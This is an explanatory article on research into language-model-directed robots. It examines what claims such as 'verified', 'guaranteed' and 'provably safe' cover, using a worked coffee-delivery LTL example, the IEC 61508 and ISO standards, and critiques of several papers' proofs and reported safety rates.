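# What "provably safe", "verified" and "guaranteed" mean in research on language-model-directed robots

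## From a spoken instruction to a moving robot, and what "safe" means at each step

A language-model planner is a language model that turns an instruction in ordinary words into a sequence of robot actions. For example, given "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the model returns a list: press the lid onto the cup, pick the cup up, drive to the sofa, hand the cup over. Because the models sometimes return wrong or dangerous plans, many research groups put a check between the model and the motors. They describe the outcome with words like "verified", "guaranteed" and "provably safe".

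"Provably safe", "verified" and "guaranteed" refer to different kinds of results. They can mean that a program has shown that a plan satisfies a logical formula, that the robot broke few rules over many real or simulated runs, or that researchers have proved a statistical bound on how often the system errs. A care home deciding whether to let the robot near its residents needs to know how likely it is to hurt someone, and can't work that out from any of these results without further assumptions. The question is becoming a practical one. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

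### One instruction, six steps

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the coffee command as an example of what a household robot might be told. The command passes through six steps before the robot reaches the sofa.

The spoken instruction leaves out most of what the robot needs to know, such as the daughter's age, the temperature of the coffee and what is lying on the floor. Obi and colleagues attach to each command a profile of the person served, with a list of facts the system does not know, so that the system can ask about them before acting. Suppose the parent adds two house rules: the robot may not leave the kitchen until the lid is on the cup, and it may not drive while anyone is within half a metre of it.

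An engineer or a language model then translates the words into a specification, the written rules that a program will check the plan against. The rules consist of propositions, true-or-false statements such as "the lid is on", joined by logical operators. Meaning is often lost in this translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, were correct in meaning. This figure comes from one benchmark and one notation, so it does not carry over directly to other formal languages. The incorrect translations are mostly well formed, so a checker accepts them. For example, "anyone within half a metre" may be translated as "the user within half a metre", and the rule then protects the parent but not the child.

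The third step is the plan. The language model proposes a sequence of actions, and the checker predicts the state of the world after each one. To do this, it needs a list of the actions' effects, such as the lid being on after "press lid". It then compares the predicted states with the formula, without checking the real cup.

The robot uses sensing to judge which propositions are true in the kitchen. A camera takes a picture, a classifier computes a score for "lid on cup", and the proposition is treated as true if the score is above a threshold. Motor skills, which are controllers or trained policies, then move the joints. "Drive to the sofa" is one symbol in the plan, but carrying it out takes several seconds of acceleration, turning and braking in the hallway. The last step is the physical result, including whether the coffee arrives or spills and whether anyone gets hurt.

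### Checking a plan by hand

Many of these papers write their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order and time. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states, where each state fixes the truth value of every proposition. Three operators do most of the work:

- *always p* (written G p) is true if p holds in every state of the sequence;
- *eventually p* (F p) is true if p holds in at least one state;
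- *p until q* (p U q) is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it.

With "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), the parent's instruction and house rules become one formula:

(¬outside U lid) ∧ G ¬(driving ∧ close) ∧ F delivered

"Outside" means the robot is outside the kitchen, "close" means a person is within half a metre of the robot, and "delivered" means the daughter is holding the cup. The plan has four actions, and the drive takes up two states, one while the robot is moving and one when it is at the sofa.

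| State | The robot has just | outside | lid | driving | close | delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | received the command | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | pressed the lid on | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | picked up the cup | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | set off along the hall | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | stopped at the sofa | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | handed over the cup | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

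The sequence satisfies the formula. The "until" part holds because "lid" first becomes true in state 1, and in state 0, the only earlier state, the robot is still in the kitchen. The "always" part holds because no row has "yes" in both the "driving" and "close" columns. The "eventually" part holds because "delivered" is true in state 5. If the planner had put the lid on at the sofa, "outside" would have become true while "lid" was still false, and the check would have failed at that state.

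This is called formula satisfaction. Dantas and colleagues write π ⊨ φ to mean that the plan π satisfies the property φ, which it does if the finite sequence of states it produces satisfies φ. Real checkers handle far longer formulas and every branch a plan might take, but they test for the same thing as the table here.

### What a conditional guarantee covers

The table holds predictions. To get from it to a statement about a real robot in a real hallway, one has to assume things, and a careful paper lists them. The result is a conditional guarantee, and its general form is short:

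A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₖ ⇒ φ

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₖ all hold, the property φ holds. In the coffee example an assumption enters at every step.

| Step | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The instruction and rules contain everything that matters | Nobody mentions that the daughter is three |
| Specification | The formula means what the words mean | "Anyone" has become "the user" |
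| Plan | Each action has the effect listed for it | Pressing does not seat the lid on this cup |
| Sensing | Each proposition has the right truth value | The classifier scores a loose lid as "on" |
| Motor skills | Each skill does what its name stands for, during the whole movement | The arm swings wide in a turn and hits someone |
| Physical result | A run that satisfies the formula harms nobody | The child spills the coffee after a faultless handover |

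The assumptions about the plan, the sensing and the motor skills belong in the theorem as premises. If they hold, the real run satisfies the formula, as the predicted run did. Concluding from "the run satisfied the formula" that "nobody got hurt" also requires the assumptions about the words, the specification and the physical result, which no proof about the formula can establish.

Even if the lid is properly seated, the camera software makes no mistake and the robot stops exactly where it should, the robot could hand a cup of very hot coffee to a three-year-old, who pulls off the lid and scalds herself. It would still have satisfied every part of the formula, and it could not have satisfied "eventually delivered" without giving her the cup. An engineer can add a rule against handing hot drinks to small children, but only after somebody has thought of it. Obi and colleagues make this objection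 to checking plans against constraints in general, saying that the method catches what the engineer thought to check for and is "structurally blind to everything else". Their own definition of a safe command narrows the gap but does not close it, because it covers only the hazardous situations that are *foreseeable* for that command, and a language model is used to identify them. They say they do not attempt a universal notion of safety.

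A conditional statement also stays true when its assumptions fail. If the classifier passes a loose lid and the coffee pours over someone's feet, the accident does not refute the theorem, which covers only cases where the classifier is right. The claim "the robot is provably safe" is hard to test against events because it omits this condition, while "the robot satisfies φ whenever the lid detector is right" is easy to test.

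If a proof depends on k assumptions, and assumption i fails in at most a share εᵢ of runs, the property holds in at least 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ) of runs. Even a rigorous proof that depends on three assumptions, each failing in one run out of a hundred, guarantees the property in only 97 percent of runs. Some papers bound such errors instead of assuming they never happen. They use a coverage guarantee, which is a statistical bound on how often a set of predictions contains the correct answer.

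### "Verified" and "safety property" in formal methods

These papers take their vocabulary from two fields. One is formal methods, which *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes as mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. In this field, "verified" means that a system meets a particular specification. Calling a system "verified" without naming the specification is incomplete, like calling someone "taller" without saying than whom. If the coffee plan is verified against the rule about the lid, this shows only that the plan follows that rule.

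"Safety property" is the easier term to misunderstand. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977 for properties of the form "something bad never happens", as opposed to liveness properties, "something good eventually happens". The "bad" thing can be anything. "The robot never puts a blue cup on the left-hand shelf" is a safety property, even though violating it hurts nobody. It qualifies because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the robot does later can undo it. By this classical definition, the "always" part of the coffee formula is a safety property, while "eventually delivered" is a liveness property.

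The term "safety property" has become looser in the planning literature. Dantas and colleagues apply it to any temporal-logic formula over a plan's actions and states, which would include "eventually delivered". A paper can therefore report that its plans satisfy all their safety properties when some of those properties require only that the job gets done.

### "Safe" in the standards

The other profession is safety engineering, whose definitions are in documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. The *IEC61508 Guide*, which explains the standard, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* describes functional safety as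 the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly.

For machines, the base text is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The hot coffee is a hazard, the child holding it is in a hazardous situation, and the scald is the harm. Obi and colleagues adopt this chain of definitions, though they also credit ISO 12100 with the phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO's introduction to the standard instead describes a machine performing its intended functions over its life cycle "where risk has been adequately reduced".

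Both wordings make safety a matter of degree, whereas a formula is either satisfied or not. ISO uses the term residual risk for the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. A proof cannot determine how much remaining risk is too much. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the 2010 text, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least in line with the law.

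ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1, third edition, 2025) does not cover the coffee robot. It uses the terms of ISO 12100, but it applies to industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public and explicitly excludes service robots and household products. ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine and no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only an application, meaning a robot with its tools, task and surroundings, can be developed, verified and validated for work alongside people. This matters for research claims about language-model planners, which are an even smaller part of the application than the robot.

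ISO 13482 covers household robots. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO, 2014), deals mainly with hazards to people but includes hazards to pets and property where appropriate, which ISO 12100 leaves out. ISO (2014) notes that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed at the time. A successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the approval stage as a final draft.

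IEC 61508 is also being revised. Voting on the third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition remains in force until then. According to the draft released for comment by BSI, the British standards body, the new edition will apply on its own to one class of AI software, but a second class will also have to meet extra requirements from a separate specification.

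### Verification, validation and certification

Safety engineers use "verification" much as formal-methods researchers do, to mean confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its stated requirements. They pair it with validation, which means confirming that the requirements are right for a specific use. In the coffee example, the table of states is verification. Validation would mean finding out whether the formula is adequate for a home with a three-year-old, and the scalded child is a validation failure in a fully verified system. A paper that reports only verification is legitimate work, but someone else still has to do the validation.

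Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a standard. The organisation that writes the standard does not issue the certification. IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions part of IEC 61508, for example, carries the usual notice that IEC does not attest conformity and that independent certification bodies do. Manufacturers may also declare conformity on their own responsibility, as they do for most machinery in the European Union, where certain listed categories require an independent "notified body". Neither a self-declaration nor a research paper is certification in the sense used here. In control theory, a "safety certificate" is a mathematical object whose existence proves a property, without any outside body examining the robot.

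A proof can still be part of the evidence for certification. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, and that formal methods can help provide it. On that view, a theorem about the coffee plan belongs in the certification file with the hazard analysis, the test records and the measured stopping distances.

### The failure rates IEC 61508 asks for

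IEC 61508 attaches numbers to safety functions. A safety function is something a control system does to reach or keep a safe state, for example cutting the drive when a person comes within half a metre. The standard sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), and each level has a target for dangerous failures, the ones that leave the function unable to protect anybody. The 2010 edition sets these ranges:

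| Level | Function needed at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure each time | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

People walk past a household robot many times a day, so the right-hand column applies to its protective stop. Even the loosest target there, 10⁻⁵ per hour, allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The upper limit for SIL 3 is one in more than a thousand years. These rates cover random faults, mostly in hardware. The standard prescribes development and review methods for design mistakes, such as a wrong specification, because a flawed rule fails the same way every time the situation arises.

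Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. It would make 100 mistakes a day, or about four an hour. Most would endanger nobody, but if even one in a thousand did, the robot would make about 0.004 dangerous mistakes an hour, some 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1 in the table. The comparison is rough because the standard's targets apply to the protective function, not to everything the robot does. A designer would normally leave the planner as it is and add a separate, much simpler stop that meets the target. Robot papers usually report results as a share of test runs, and converting that into failures per hour requires knowing how long the runs lasted and how often a person was in the way.

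## Proofs: what is shown when a plan is called provably safe

To support a safety claim, some research groups prove a theorem about the robot or build the planner so that it can't output a plan that breaks a given rule. Unlike a claim based on test runs, such a claim covers every run, as long as its assumptions hold. The papers differ in whether the proof is about something physical, such as the robot's position in a room, or only about a list of symbols. They also differ in how many of the assumptions appear in the title and abstract.

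### Keeping a robot clear of obstacles

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o steers small wheeled robots. The model receives the robot's position and heading, its distance readings and the distance to the goal. It returns a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the next few steps, and a safety layer checks these numbers before they reach the motors. According to the abstract, the method needs no explicit model of the robot and "provides rigorous safety guarantees against unsafe behaviors".

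The check is a form of reachability analysis, which means working out every state the robot could end up in and comparing those states with the obstacles. Hafez and colleagues describe the robot's movement by

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ

where xₖ is the state at step k (position and heading), uₖ is the command and wₖ is noise, such as wheel slip. Nobody knows the function f, so they estimate the reachable set from recorded data:

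1. They drive the robot for 600 steps in an empty environment and record the state before each step, the command, and the state after it.
2. For each step of a proposed plan, they fit a linear model to these records, centred on the state and command in question.
3. They find the largest errors the linear model makes on the records, in each direction, and turn them into a box.
4. They add a margin for situations missing from the records. Its half-width is L\*δ/2. The Lipschitz constant L\* limits how fast the robot's response can change as the state and command change, and δ is the greatest distance from any possible situation to the nearest recorded one.
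5. They apply the linear model to the whole current set and enlarge the result by the noise, the box and the margin. This gives the set for the next step.

The sets are deliberately larger than necessary, because a set that is too large only causes false alarms, while one that is too small can miss a collision. Suppose a robot in a corridor plans three steps of 10 cm. Its starting position is uncertain by 1 cm, and noise, model error and margin each add 1 cm per step. After three steps the set extends 10 cm either side of 30 cm, so it ends at 40 cm. The check rejects the plan if there is a box at 38 cm, although the robot would probably stop short of it, and accepts the plan if the box is at 45 cm. But if the margin should have been 3 cm per step, the robot could get as far as 46 cm and hit the box at 45 cm, even though the plan passed the check.

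The calculation has to run while the robot drives, so Hafez and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre and a list of vectors, which are quick to add together. One pass took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. A linear program, a small optimisation problem, then tests whether any set shares a point with an obstacle. If one does, the safety layer gradually adjusts the speeds and turning rates to remove the overlap. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot falls back on the previous safe plan, which ends in a full stop.

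The paper's only theorem states that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe under this procedure. The proof is by induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stand still. At each later step, it either gets a new plan that has passed the check or keeps its old safe plan, and both end in a stop. The argument doesn't depend on what GPT-4o outputs, so the theorem also covers nonsensical and malicious commands. The theorem is about movement through space, which is more closely related to injury than a formula about symbols is. However, "safe" here means only that the robot is outside the obstacle region at each time step, so a robot that brakes at once and never moves again counts as safe.

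### What has to be true in the hallway

The theorem depends on assumptions that Hafez and colleagues state openly in the body of the paper:

- Obstacles stand still during a run, though they may be somewhere else in the next one. The induction starts from a robot that brakes and is then safe for ever, which is true only if nothing comes towards it.
- The robot senses all obstacles instantly. The simulated robot in the experiments measures distance along 19 or 37 rays, depending on the test world, and the rays are five degrees apart. At a distance of two metres, this leaves 17 cm between neighbouring rays, enough room for a chair leg. For robots with limited sensing, the paper suggests calculating a minimum detection distance from top speed and braking distance.
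- The noise stays within a known range. A shove from a passer-by would probably fall outside it.
- The bounds estimated from the data are valid, both for the recordings and for later use. If the robot never drove through the situations in which it responds most sharply, the estimate of L\* can be too low, and the margin is then too small, as in the corridor.
- The robot can always brake to a standstill within a fixed number of steps and then stay there. It also has to respond in the same way wherever it is, and a rug on a polished floor may be enough to break that.

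The algorithm as printed also differs slightly from the theorem. The theorem requires the check at every step, but the algorithm runs it only when an obstacle is within a set distance. The difference doesn't matter if that distance is longer than the robot can travel before it stops.

The experiments fit the assumptions. A TurtleBot3, a small research robot, drove in simulation among cubes and through a furnished house. A model car drove between boxes in a laboratory where ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions for the TurtleBot3 but don't give the number of runs. They write that the results show the system's "readiness for real-world applications" and, in their conclusion, present the work as a way to ensure safe operation in "dynamic and unpredictable environments". Neither the theorem nor the tests support these claims. They refer readers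 to other methods for moving obstacles, so the theorem doesn't cover the daughter running down the hall to get her coffee. None of the listed assumptions appears in the abstract.

### Voting on a formula, then enforcing it

The safety layer has a rule against hitting things built in, but a rule like the one about the lid has to be translated first. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025) deals with translating a rule and following it separately. Its abstract describes plans "adhering to user commands with high confidence", and the paper defines safety as the planner's compliance with the commands it gets. By that definition, a plan that correctly carries out a dangerous command counts as safe.

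For the translation, a language model explains and paraphrases the command 20 times. A second model, trained for this work on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas, writes ten LTL formulas for each paraphrase. A program groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and selects the largest group. In one of the paper's examples, the command is "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B." Most of the formulas shown require that whenever the robot is at A, it must be at B in the next step. One paraphrase turned the command into an instruction to visit A first and B afterwards, so its formula requires the robot to go to A, which the original command does not. The program discards that formula because it is not in the largest group.

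Wu and colleagues justify the vote by noting that a majority can give high confidence when a model is more than 50 percent accurate. This holds if the votes are independent. If 200 translators worked independently and each was right 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right in more than 99 percent of cases. But here one model processes the same command many times, so its errors are likely to repeat. Voting raised accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 percent on the drone commands, and from 87.4 to 95.2 percent on a second set of tasks, in which a robot arm sorts blocks. Two hundred independent votes at 88.4 percent accuracy would almost never produce a wrong majority, so the remaining 2 percent of errors on the drone commands probably come from commands that the model gets wrong in the same way most of the time.

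The plan must then satisfy the winning formula. A program converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the plan one step at a time and tracks which parts of the rule remain to be satisfied. Suppose the rule is to visit landmark B before landmark A, and the planning model gives probabilities of 0.75 to "go to A", 0.19 to B and 0.04 to D. The automaton shows that no continuation can satisfy the rule after "go to A", so the program sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.76 for B and 0.16 for D. The model then chooses again. Safety Chip, an earlier system, also checks each step against an automaton, but it prompts the model to reconsider instead of blocking the choice.

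The guarantee covers only this second stage. It ensures that a finished plan obeys the formula that won the vote, but the formula matches the command only with some probability. Wu and colleagues measured that probability, which is more informative than assuming a correct translation. In tests, 95.2 percent of the drone plans and 93.6 percent of the block-sorting plans complied with the original command. When invalid steps were not blocked, the figures were 80.8 and 69.6 percent.

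All the drone plans finished their tasks, but 4.8 percent of them broke a rule, even though only 2 percent of translations were wrong. If enforcement works as described, every one of those violations should come from a translation error. The paper gives no breakdown of them. The two percentages may count different things, since a single task carries up to five constraints.

Very little theory covers what happens downstream when the formula is wrong. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, there is still little analysis of how robust a controller remains when a language model gives it uncertain goals and constraints.

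### An expert's signature, or a specification taken as given

Translation errors can also be handled by having a person check the formula. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) claims "end-to-end assurance" for cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machinery) that use a language model to plan. The model translates the user's constraints into formulas, and a human expert reviews them and sends them back until they are right. The model then proposes a complete plan. Standard verification tools check the plan and, if it fails, report which step broke a rule and why. This repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit, 20 rounds in the main tests.

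One of their examples shows why the expert matters. A driver has to have visited cities C and D before going to G, and the model writes

always (¬g U (c ∧ d))

This is correct if c means "the driver has already been to C". If c meant "the driver is in C now", no route could satisfy the formula, since nobody can be in two cities at once. The verification tool works only with the symbols, so it can't determine which meaning the user intended.

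In the body of *SafePilot*, Xu and colleagues limit the guarantee to plans that the system outputs, and the system may output none. Elsewhere, they write that because the final plan adheres to the specifications and the goal, it ensures "the overall safety of the LLM-enabled CPS". That would follow only if the formulas ruled out every way of causing harm. In the experiments, the formulas state which block a robot arm may lift and which city comes before which. The checks also cover less than the term "end-to-end" suggests. A real robot arm did carry out a verified plan in a demonstration, but the checks stop at the list of actions and don't cover the arm's movement.

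About seven months later, the same three researchers and a fourth used much more exact wording in *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They state that any guarantee of validity is "relative to the supplied task specification" and assumes that the checking program works correctly. They say it does not cover errors in connecting the task to the real world, omissions in the symbolic model, or failures of perception or physical execution. They also restrict the problem to settings in which every action has one predictable effect and the planner knows the complete state.

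While the model is reasoning, the system pauses it at words such as "wait" or "hmm", has it write out the plan implied so far, and passes that plan to VAL, an established checker for PDDL plans. If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it. This prevents the model from abandoning a correct plan. In one set of tasks, 84.4 percent of the largest model's failures came after it had already produced a valid plan. Averaged over all the PDDL tasks, that model's success rate rose from 82.8 to 93.2 percent.

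Even in *SafeInferCom*, Xu and colleagues explain, the label "unsafe" in their standard benchmarks mostly means that an action's preconditions do not hold, such as when a plan moves a block while another block is still on top of it. Such a plan cannot be carried out as written, but it isn't especially dangerous. They also say that adding a translation step from ordinary language would weaken the guarantee. Their own robot-arm demonstration has a similar step, since a vision-language model writes the initial state from a photograph and VAL then takes that state as true.

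### A rule learned from demonstrations

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learns the rule for movement from recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control, instead of having an expert write it. All the recorded runs count as acceptable, so the researchers create bad examples by distorting them, for instance by making the robot go too fast or crowd the people in front of it. A search guided by a language model then looks for a formula that the originals satisfy and the distorted copies break. The formula is written in signal temporal logic (STL), which works like LTL but describes measured quantities such as speed and distance. The one they found consists of 17 "always" clauses, one of which requires the robot to keep a clearance of at least 0.48 metres.

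The paper's full title ends in "with Spatio-Temporal Guarantees", which the abstract specifies as symbolic validity and satisfaction of a constraint learned from data. In the execution loop, the robot sets off along a route only if VAL accepts the plan and the waypoints satisfy the learned formula. A monitor then keeps checking the measured movement, because people walk into routes that were clear a moment earlier. Nukapotula and colleagues write that "Guarantees are relative to" the formula, and that it covers only the norms represented in their distortions and list of signals.

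They also measured how well the formula detects physical contact, a measurement that is rare in this literature. Of 1,696 cases from simulated runs in which the robot touched a person, the formula flagged 51.8 percent. It also flagged about 22 percent of 2,599 stretches without contact. Nearly half of the contacts happened during movement that satisfied the formula, so even a flawless proof that the robot obeys it would leave a good deal of risk.

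In five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 walking pedestrians, the robot completed every route and collided once, when a dense group left it no acceptable alternative within the time for replanning. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. In tests on a real robot, a simpler monitor with a one-metre limit, not the learned formula, triggered the replanning. By that monitor's measurements, the robot once came within 2.5 cm of a person, without contact. These hardware tests show that the replanning works on a real robot, but they provide no evidence about the formula in the title's guarantee.

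Nukapotula and colleagues also use learned formulas to correct other controllers. In a driving benchmark, a separate set of rules learned from driving logs reduced collisions from 14 to 4. A formula used this way offers no guarantee, because the system picks the candidate action with the best margin even when every candidate breaks the rule.

### A shield for every case in the model

A formula can also take the surroundings into account. *SafeTap*, a paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez from the 2026 conference on knowledge representation (KR), presents a shield for a four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. A shield is a program between the language model and the robot that lets acceptable actions through and replaces the others. The paper describes the combined behaviour of model and shield as "correct-by-construction with respect to the specification", whatever the language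 model commands and however the environment changes.

The construction treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment sets the terrain, slope, distance to the nearest obstacle, wind, battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot. The robot responds with an action, which includes a gait, a speed from 0 to 15 and a turn. The specification consists of rules like "speed at most 3 on slippery terrain" and "no galloping when the slope is above 8". A synthesis program searches for a strategy that satisfies the rules against every sequence of moves the environment could make. If it finds one, that strategy is the shield, and its existence proves the claim. Otherwise, the program reports that the specification is unrealisable. The proof covers every situation the model can express, which is more than a check of a single plan would cover.

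But the model can represent only what fits into 20 bits for the environment and 17 for the action. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't generate the whole controller this way because, they write, terrain geometry, contact forces and uncertain perception "cannot be faithfully captured in a small finite abstraction". The shield uses the same abstraction, so if the sensors report a wet floor as flat and dry, the shield permits a gallop and the specification remains satisfied. The synthesis also doesn't show that a robot at speed 3 keeps its footing on ice, because the engineers put the number 3 into the rule and the proof takes it as given.

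In simulation, the shield reduced rule violations to zero. With a person giving the orders, the unshielded system had committed 495 in 480 runs of 1,000 steps each. This result is a useful test of the software, but the theorem already implies it, since the simulator passes observations to the shield in the same encoding that the rules use. The abstract omits the phrase about the specification and describes the robot as maintaining "safety under adversarial and dynamic environmental conditions". In their conclusion, Rodríguez and Sánchez call the work a first step towards deployment and say that moving to a physical robot will require dealing with sensor noise, contact forces and the mismatch between real quantities and their coarse encoding.

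### Claims, proofs and assumptions side by side

| Paper | Wording of the claim | What the proof or construction covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafez and colleagues | "rigorous safety guarantees" | The robot is outside the obstacle region at every time step | Obstacles stand still, and the robot senses all of them instantly |
| Wu and colleagues | "adhering to user commands with high confidence" | A finished plan obeys the formula that won the vote | The winning formula means what the command means |
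| Xu and colleagues, *SafePilot* | "end-to-end assurance" | Any plan the system outputs satisfies the approved formulas | The expert approved the right formulas |
| Xu and colleagues, *SafeInferCom* | Validity "relative to the supplied task specification" | A plan that passes the check is executable and reaches the goal in the symbolic model | The symbolic model is complete, and every action has its predicted effect |
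| Nukapotula and colleagues | "Spatio-Temporal Guarantees" | The plan is symbolically valid, and each route satisfies the learned formula when the robot sets off | The learned formula separates harmful from harmless movement |
| Rodríguez and Sánchez | "correct-by-construction with respect to the specification" | Every action obeys the rules in every situation the model can express | The encoded readings describe the real surroundings correctly |

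## Experiments: what a reported safety rate counts

Research groups that prove something about a robot's plans often also test the system and report a safety rate, the share of test runs in which the robot broke no rule in the specification. Testing can expose errors that a proof assumes won't occur, such as a mistranslated instruction, but only if the researchers score the runs against something other than the formula that already constrains the robot. The rate also depends on which rules they chose and how they count runs in which the robot refused to act. Much stronger language models have since replaced most of the ones tested, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

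### House rules for a four-legged robot

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, offer "verifiable guarantees that safety constraints will not be violated". Their system, Safety Chip, sits between a language model and a robot and works in four steps:

1. A person writes rules in English, and GPT-4 translates each one into LTL.
2. An expert in LTL checks the translations.
3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
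4. The language model proposes one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the program discards it, adds an explanation of the violation to the model's prompt and asks for another action.

In one example, the task is to go to the toilet, and the planner first proposes walking to the bathroom. One rule requires visiting the living room before the bathroom, and another requires visiting the bedroom before the living room. After two rejections, the planner settles on the order bedroom, living room, bathroom, toilet.

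The first tests took place in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 20 tasks and one to five rules per task. In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, while the other set also included rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The program read the truth of every proposition directly from the simulator, so there were no sensing errors.

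| Planner | Room rules: task completed | Room rules: safety rate | Room and object rules: task completed | Room and object rules: safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that does not know the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Language model with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

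This rate has little to do with danger, as the first row shows. A planner that had never seen the rules happened to obey all of them in about a third of the runs. The other runs count as unsafe because the robot did something like enter the kitchen before the bathroom.

The 100 percent in the last row follows from the design, like the zero violations with the shield in *SafeTap*. Yang and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the robot enters a state that the automaton marks as invalid, and the program blocks exactly those states. The row above is more informative, because the program there enforced some formulas that mistranslated the rules, and the robot broke the intended rules in 16 and 6 percent of the runs. These formulas also interfered with the tasks, which lowered the completion rates to 76 and 88 percent.

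The researchers then tested Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. They again report a safety rate of 100 percent, against 34 percent for a language model with the rules in its prompt. Because they wanted to test planning under many rules, they assumed that the checked formulas contained no mistranslation and that nothing mechanical failed. They ran each of two tasks twice. Four runs can't produce the 98 percent completion rate they also report, so they probably repeated the procedure for each number of rules from one to ten, which would make about 40 runs. Even so, there were only two tasks, and the language model ran at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so a second run of the same task adds little evidence.

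One of the two tasks was to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. They include:

- "you can visit hallway at most three times"
- "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book"
- "never pick up phone"
- a requirement to go to the statue at some point after being in the hallway.

None of the ten rules mentions a person. Five are liveness properties, meaning they require something to happen eventually. The planner needed 17 actions to satisfy all ten rules, while the example plan in its prompt had five. It turned on the coffee machine, which no rule required it to turn off again. It also delivered the book, took some mail to the office table, and visited the television and the statue.

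Arbitrary rules suit this experiment because a language model can't guess them from common sense. But the 100 percent safety rate means that the robot did things in the prescribed order. When Yang and colleagues published the paper at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, they kept the rates and the assumptions but left out the appendix with the ten rules, which is on the project's website. In both versions, they cite IEC 61508, which they call "ISO 61508", as a reason for the work, but say that meeting the standard is beyond the work's scope.

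### A violation rate of zero by design

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, write that their system "effectively guarantees safety-compliance" and support this with a violation rate of 0 percent. No robot was involved. The system, AutoSafeLTL, turns driving directions into an LTL formula and checks the formula against a safety rule. The check is called language inclusion:

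L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

L(φ) is the set of all state sequences that satisfy the new formula φ, and L(ψ) is the set of those that satisfy the rule ψ. If L(φ) lies inside L(ψ), nothing that carries out the directions can break the rule. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample, one language model explains it, and another rewrites the formula. This continues until a formula passes or the system has made 25 attempts.

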